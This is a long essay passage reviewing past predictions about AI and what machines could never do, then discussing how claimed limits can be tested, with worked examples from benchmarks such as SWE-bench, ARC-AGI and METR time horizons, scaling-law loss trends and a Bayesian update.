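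Marvin Minsky may never have made the prediction he is best known for. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could explore the Moon for months, although the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor. It is fairer to judge Minsky on his published 1967 prediction that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that was due in 1997, when computers could play chess but couldn't hold a conversation.

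More recently, in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts, and Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

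Hinton's reasoning was sound for reading scans, but that is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scan a patient needs. Simon and Newell's generation made the same mistake on a larger scale when they treated chess as a stand-in for the rest of human thought.

### Things no machine would ever do

In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. In his example, a boy finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a child's play enclosure, and Bar-Hillel said that no existing or imaginable program could work out which one the sentence meant.

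He argued that readers know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and that a machine would need the same knowledge. People would have to give it a universal encyclopedia, an idea he thought too fanciful to discuss. For decades he seemed to be right. According to Muehlhauser, an American advisory committee found in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so, and the government cancelled its funding for the research.

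Language models now translate the sentence correctly. An extract in Fortune (2026) from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* explains that nobody gives these models anything like a dictionary, and that they develop their own way of representing word meanings as they learn to predict text. It quotes Hinton's 2018 remark that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people." Bar-Hillel was right that translation takes knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write it down.

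In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this 18 years later. Hofstadter had assumed that the best chess requires general intelligence, and concluded that champion chess programs were far away. The optimists of the 1950s had made the same assumption but concluded that general intelligence was close.

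Hofstadter later said he doubted that human-level AI would happen "in the next couple of centuries", in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum. In a 2023 interview, he said that recent language models had made some of his core beliefs collapse, and that he was afraid AI would soon far surpass humans. His reversal shows how much the models surprised someone who had spent his career thinking about minds. But he was reacting to the same systems as everyone else, so his reversal isn't separate evidence of what they will do next.

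The psychologist Steven Pinker was more careful. When he discussed in 2022 whether each larger version of GPT would avoid the blunders critics had found in the one before, he said, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He thought huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one. Within a year, GPT-4 avoided many of its predecessor's blunders, and many people were using language models for email.

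Pinker had also said that such success wouldn't show that people use language the way GPT does, and he admitted that these networks had already refuted his intuitions about their abilities. He was wrong only about what the larger models could do. His point about people still holds, particularly because children learn from much less text than GPT does.

Also in 2022, Yann LeCun made a prediction that was much easier to test. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it were "GPT-5000". GPT-4 answered questions like this correctly in March 2023, about 14 months later.

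Few people write that an object on a table moves when the table does, but many write about waiters carrying glasses on trays and cups sliding off desks in an earthquake. A network trained to predict this text can learn the rule even if the text never states it. LeCun therefore chose an example that text could teach to support his broader view that machines will need to learn from video and from acting in the world. That view may still be right about robots.

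### One layer or two?

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, by contrast, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved their claims. A perceptron, in its simplest form, is a neural network with one layer. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

The standard example of what it can't do is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the threshold $\theta$. To get all four cases right, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

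| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0\le\theta$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1>\theta$ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2>\theta$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1+w_2\le\theta$ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Under the first condition, $\theta$ isn't negative, so $2\theta\geq\theta$ and therefore $w_1+w_2>\theta$. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

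A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>0.5$, meaning at least one input is 1, and another outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>1.5$, meaning both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

Minsky and Papert proved more general results than this. For instance, a perceptron that computes whether the number of 1s in its input is odd needs at least one part that receives every input. They knew that networks could have more layers, but nobody had a good way to train such networks. They wrote that, in their intuitive judgment, extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". Many readers thought the book's conclusions applied to neural networks in general. Muehlhauser quotes a leading textbook, which says that funding for neural network research soon "dwindled to almost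 nothing".

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Today's language models train in essentially this way. The theorems in *Perceptrons* still hold, but the guess about deeper networks was unproven and turned out to be wrong.

### Sceptics who were right for a time

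In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British body that funded science. He reported that the field's discoveries had not had the impact researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each extra step of a problem, and argued that a program that worked on a toy example would therefore be hopeless on a real one. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

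Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed. Researchers later got around the combinatorial explosion by training networks to predict which possibilities are worth examining, an approach few people in 1973 expected to work. In a television debate that year, he also called the general-purpose robot a mirage, and more than fifty years later no robot can do whatever a householder asks. In 1990, his claims would have looked almost entirely right. His criticism still holds for blind search, but it was a poor reason for Britain to stop looking for better methods.

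Predictions about driverless cars have a similar history on a shorter timescale. According to Discover (2021), AI researchers surveyed by an Oxford group in 2015 expected machines to master driving, translation and high-school essays relatively soon. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. Sceptics pointed out that driving on an empty motorway is easy and that most of the difficulty comes from rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

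The roboticist Rodney Brooks was one of them. He published dated predictions in January 2018, including that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks had been much more accurate than Musk about the years up to 2020, but this prediction was about eight years too pessimistic. His reason for expecting delays wasn't enough to predict how long they would last.

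### Better reasons

Claude Shannon made one of the best early forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying at a 1961 panel discussion that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might require "a different type of computer than any we have today". He had in mind a machine whose components would work together in groups, with no single component doing a job that anyone could easily describe. Two years later he said he expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells for a decade or two, unless researchers made a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

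Shannon identified what existing machines were bad at, explained it by how they worked, and said what would have to change. The change he described fits the neural networks that eventually succeeded fairly well, although they run on conventional chips. Dreyfus's 1965 attack on symbolic AI also explained why that method would struggle. Muehlhauser had expected to dislike it but found it largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

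Bar-Hillel, Lighthill and LeCun also each made a good point about a method. But they or their readers wrongly concluded that no machine would do a task because one method couldn't, or that a machine couldn't learn something from text because nobody writes it down. The optimists tended to make the mistake of assuming that success on one task would carry over to all the others. Recognizing these errors would not have told anyone when machines would succeed. Shannon's forecast has held up so well partly because he gave no date for the new kind of computer.

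Like Clarke's list of mistaken experts, these examples are a biased sample, because people remember the forecasts that make the best stories. People can quote Herbert Simon, Minsky and Hinton to argue that AI is always overhyped, or Bar-Hillel, Hofstadter and LeCun to argue that sceptics are always wrong. To find out which mistake is more common, we need forecasts that weren't chosen because they were wrong.

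### Ninety-five forecasts and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that 34 per cent of expert predictions and 39 per cent of non-expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 forecasters named a date within five years of the end of their own expected lifespan.

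Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. The column the study used recorded how people reached their predictions, and some forecasters, including I. J. Good, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted this and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

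Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers. The difference doesn't show which group knew more, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared current forecasts with 15 that had already failed, and found that both groups tended to put human-level AI about 20 years away. They took this as a sign that newer forecasts had the same faults. But a prediction made in 1990 for the year 2060 could not have failed by 2012, so any collection of failed forecasts will consist mostly of those that looked only a short way ahead. Their stronger point is that experts need quick feedback to become good at predicting, and someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait a whole career for it.

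The 95 forecasts were not a fair sample either. In a cleaned-up version with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who volunteered a prediction in public gave dates roughly ten years earlier than similar people who answered a survey, probably because people with startling views have more reason to announce them.

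In 1972, two years after the *Life* article, 67 British and American computer scientists took part in the oldest survey on when machines would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that one person said ten years, 16 said twenty, 20 said fifty and 26 said more than fifty. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the typical answer was further in the future than in almost every survey since. No machine had reached human level by 2022, when the fifty years ran out, so 37 of these 63 answers were too early and 26 were right.

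Surveys have their own weaknesses. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts. As a group, they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, and the same chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that their answers depended on whether they were asked about tasks or occupations.

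### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous year and a half, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

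| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
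| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast was even further off. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the estimate was off by about 28 years, nearly as large an error as Simon and Newell's about chess. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He says he expected a bigger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

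Most forecasters, including Todd, did correctly expect that AI would have no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. The period is also short, and benchmarks in mathematics and programming cover the areas where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about household robots might have turned out differently.

AI Forecast Ledger gives nearly the opposite impression. Of the five predictions the site had settled by August 2026, only one had come true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a claim by Anthropic's chief executive about AI writing 90 per cent of code. But the site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be bold. Both results can be correct, because the most excited people in the field expected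 advances too early while nearly everyone else expected them too late.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was bolder than almost any other detailed forecast. It described AI research becoming fully automated during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but most people made a much larger error in the other direction.

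### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November the same group brought its forecasts forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected this soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

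Their main evidence was METR's report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance of happening so soon, even with the most aggressive assumptions any of them held. They deserve credit for publishing this, but the new dates come partly from a model that has just been badly wrong. They also warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made errors.

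Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and complains that many people were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says he expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had argued for the previous year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job was holding them back.

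Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI abilities will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software could be enough. Kokotajlo expects that once AI can do all the work of AI research, each improvement will help produce the next, even if the supply of chips and data hardly grows. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this loop would last long. METR's report shows that AI is speeding up research now, while companies are also adding chips, so the report doesn't show how far software alone would get.

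Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

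## How can a limit on AI be tested in advance?

A claim that machines will never do something has no end date, so nobody can score it like an ordinary forecast. People can still test it now, but they have to state it precisely, check the argument behind it, give machines a fair test, and decide beforehand how much the result should change their minds.

### Say what would refute it

Nobody can test the claim "AI can't plan", because a critic can dismiss any success as not really planning. A testable claim specifies the ability, the machines and the result that would refute it. For example, a critic could predict that by the end of 2027, no public language model that can run code and spend $100 a task will plan more than half of 50 unpublished conferences to a standard that professional organisers accept. This prediction covers only one method and one deadline, so it is closer to "not soon"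 than to "logically impossible". Even if the models failed, the stronger claims would remain unproved.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the same discipline applies to the word "general". He defines a system's generality as an average:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\bigl[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\bigr]$$

- $A$ is the system, and $B$ is its budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools.
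- $\tau$ is a task, and $\mu$ is the mix of tasks, meaning how often each kind comes up.
- $\Pi$ is the system's score on a task when it stays within the budget.

Suppose a machine gets 95 per cent on writing tasks and 50 per cent on spreadsheets, while a person gets 80 per cent on both. The machine averages 86 per cent and beats the person if four-fifths of the work is writing, but averages 59 per cent and loses if four-fifths is spreadsheets. So "the machine is above human level" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the mix of tasks. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify the mix are undefined, which is worse than false, because no evidence can count for or against them.

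He also argues that a tiny change in the mix can turn a system that qualifies as AGI into one that doesn't. This is true of any definition with a pass mark. If scores run from 0 to 1, changing 1 per cent of the mix moves the average by at most 0.01, so on this measure only a system already close to the pass mark could stop qualifying.

### Try the argument on brains

An argument proves too much if the same steps would also lead to a false conclusion. One easy check is to replace "machine" with "brain". Another is to replace the supposedly impossible task with one that machines already do, as Guerzhoy did with ImageNet to challenge the Ingenia theorem.

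Majumdar argues that no computable procedure, including one that the system runs on itself, can reliably certify that a system is AGI. His argument, which is a good one to practise on, relies on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

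No checker can always tell whether a program prints "hello". For any program $P$ that prints nothing, someone could write a new program that runs $P$ and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" if and only if $P$ stops, so a checker that always worked would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to whether a program prints "hello" as much as to whether it has general intelligence, and programmers still find out what their programs print by running them. It gives no more reason to doubt that people can gather good evidence about AGI than about anything else software does. Medical boards can't be certain that a surgeon is competent either, so they use exams and supervised practice. Majumdar infers that a machine can't improve itself if its method relies on certifying its own generality, but a machine could instead test each new version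 and keep the better one.

Majumdar writes that humans don't satisfy any formal notion of generality either, because they do well in familiar surroundings and badly elsewhere. His results therefore can't show that machines must fall short of people.

Sometimes the person making an argument has a reason to exempt brains. Lucas thought that minds weren't machines, and Landgrebe and Smith think that evolution can produce what engineers can't. In such cases the substitution shows which premise the argument depends on, though it doesn't refute the argument. People can then ask whether that premise is true.

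### A failure has many possible causes

One success at a task, without help and without having seen the answer, shows that a machine can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the machine may lack the ability, the question may be faulty, or the machine may have needed clearer instructions, more time or better tools. Researchers call the work of bringing out what a model can do "elicitation".

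In *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper that Marcus drew on, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on four puzzles that could be made harder in small steps. The models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, swap two sets of checkers along a line, ferry people across a river and rearrange stacks of blocks, while a simulator checked every move. On easy versions, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Reasoning models did better on medium versions, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. The Apple team took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

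Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, answered within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He wrote it with Claude's help, and later said it was partly a joke and contained mistakes. But he was right that some versions of the river puzzle had no solution. In this puzzle, several people, each with an agent, must cross a river by boat, and nobody may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. A boat that holds three people can never get six or more pairs across. The Apple team had included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

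Lawsen also blamed the models' output limit for their failures. With 13 discs, the Tower of Hanoi takes 8,191 moves. At ten tokens a move, that is about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. Some broke off and described the remaining pattern instead. However, 10 discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size.

Later in 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments without the impossible cases. Models then solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, but they still went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work in stages. The earlier collapse on river puzzles was therefore due to a fault in the test, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi showed a real weakness in the models of 2025.

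A model's scores can collapse on longer puzzles even if its error rate per move stays the same. LeCun's formula for errors applies to the Tower of Hanoi because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. A model that got 999 moves in 1,000 right would solve the puzzle 77 per cent of the time with 8 discs, 36 per cent with 10 and 2 per cent with 12.

### What does a score measure?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and the project's code, then writes a change to the code that must pass hidden tests. Companies reported their scores with most major releases until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting them.

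OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). The most common fault was tests that required details the description never mentioned. One problem's tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, though many correct solutions didn't need it. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

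The audit covered 138 of the hardest of the benchmark's 500 problems, so it doesn't show that 59.4 per cent of the whole benchmark is faulty. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no honest solution could pass them and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 per cent. The best model at the time scored 80.9 per cent, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

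Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention, and in its working the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The projects are public, so the problems and their solutions had got into the training data, which is known as contamination. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the problems. Given only a problem's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the official solution word for word.

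Landgrebe and Smith use this audit to argue that scores exaggerate what models can do. Contamination raises scores, but tests that reject correct work lower them, and the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. They also point out that leading models scored only about 23 per cent on a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, at its release, though they accept that its tasks are also harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose to 80.3 per cent within eight months.

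That isn't clear evidence of progress either, because OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed around 75 of the broken tasks, even if it passed every sound one. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation.

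A solution can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

Companies can also distort scores by choosing what to publish. Landgrebe and Smith cite research on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If 20 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about 19 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith connect such problems with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

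A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in every setting. It is usually better to prevent contamination by using questions that the model can't have seen.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The tasks require little knowledge beyond counting, shapes and the idea of an object. The organisers keep the tasks used for official scores off the web.

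People find most of the tasks easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private tasks. For the second version, two to ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. This shows that none of the tasks requires special training, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, then reach it. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two of the best models that spring. In July GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, although the first results had looked like strong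 evidence of a limit.

How nearly depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its best score in each of two set-ups:

| Set-up | What carries over from one step to the next | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes the model chooses to write | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning as well, with a summary when the record gets long | 99.9% |

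Astra lost most of the missing 37 points in the standard set-up because of limits on what it could remember between moves. Someone who saw only that result could have mistaken the gap for a limit on its ability to learn. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard set-up, and now publishes both scores. The second set-up seems closer to the conditions people play under, since they don't forget their train of thought after each move, and the higher score shows that Astra can play these games.

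ARC Prize had also expected machines to need many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. If anything, the comparison favours people, because the median excludes those who gave up on a level.

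ARC Prize doesn't regard this as proof of AGI, and it said when it launched the games that even a near-perfect score wouldn't be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. By November 2026 its leaderboard showed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scoring above 97 per cent, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the leading models.

### Could a machine have discovered general relativity?

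Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test that deals with contamination in another way. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is a clever choice because most of the ingredients of general relativity already existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts. The answer is also easy to check. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun bends passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc, about half the correct figure of 1.75. A system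 that derived 1.75 for starlight and 43 for Mercury from one theory would have gone well beyond its sources.

A careless tester could still give the answer away. A modern edition of an old book may include an introduction written later, and a prompt that asks for "a theory of gravity as curved spacetime" contains Einstein's main idea. Testers would need to agree on the prompt in advance and search the training text for anything written later.

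If the system succeeded, that would be excellent evidence that machines can do original science. Failure would be very weak evidence that machines can't match people, since hardly any physicist of the time could have done it. The system would also have far less text to learn from than today's models, so it might fail only because it needed more.

### Extending the line

When no test exists for an ability, people often extend a trend, and the trends that hold best are in loss. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation of loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after "I really like". The loss for a whole text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens.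 If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Their formula, called a scaling law, was roughly

$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power used in training and $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38.

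This predicts how well a model will guess text, but not which abilities it will have. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a mathematics problem, and the probability the model gives to the right answer rises from 1 to 90 per cent. The model has gone from very bad to good at mathematics, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

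Loss also leaves out a large part of how companies now make models. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

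Even the trend in loss can change suddenly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of loss for models going back to GPT-3.5, using private code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these measurements in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast made in January 2026 by extending the earlier line would have been badly wrong by the summer.

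Extending the new line instead is risky because it covers less than a year and people disagree about what caused the break. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep stretch is a period of catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

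METR's own best-known trend is closer to real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, they fitted a curve that amounts to

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

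Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta=1$, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on one-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can rely on the model for four-hour tasks.

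Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon would take about six and a half more doublings. At seven months per doubling, a model would reach it about 46 months after o3. At four months per doubling, a rate that METR thought possible after 2024, it would take about 26 months, so a modest disagreement about the doubling time moves the date by more than a year and a half.

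The choice of tasks matters as much as the slope of the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software or research. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. For the version that METR (2026) released in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so the other times were estimates. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse where success takes judgment. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, although newer models had moved from clearly below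 the required standard to borderline within a year.

Epoch AI, a research group, looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in one of them, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A trend is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few months of the same kind of task, but it is a poor guide to different tasks and can't show that a limit exists beyond the data.

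### How far should a result change your mind?

Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that some barrier stops language models from doing original research. You choose a task that the barrier ought to block. You estimate that a model has a 0.2 chance of passing if the barrier exists, since the task may be easier than it looks, and a 0.7 chance if it doesn't. The model passes. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds you started with by the ratio of those two chances:

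$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx0.12$$

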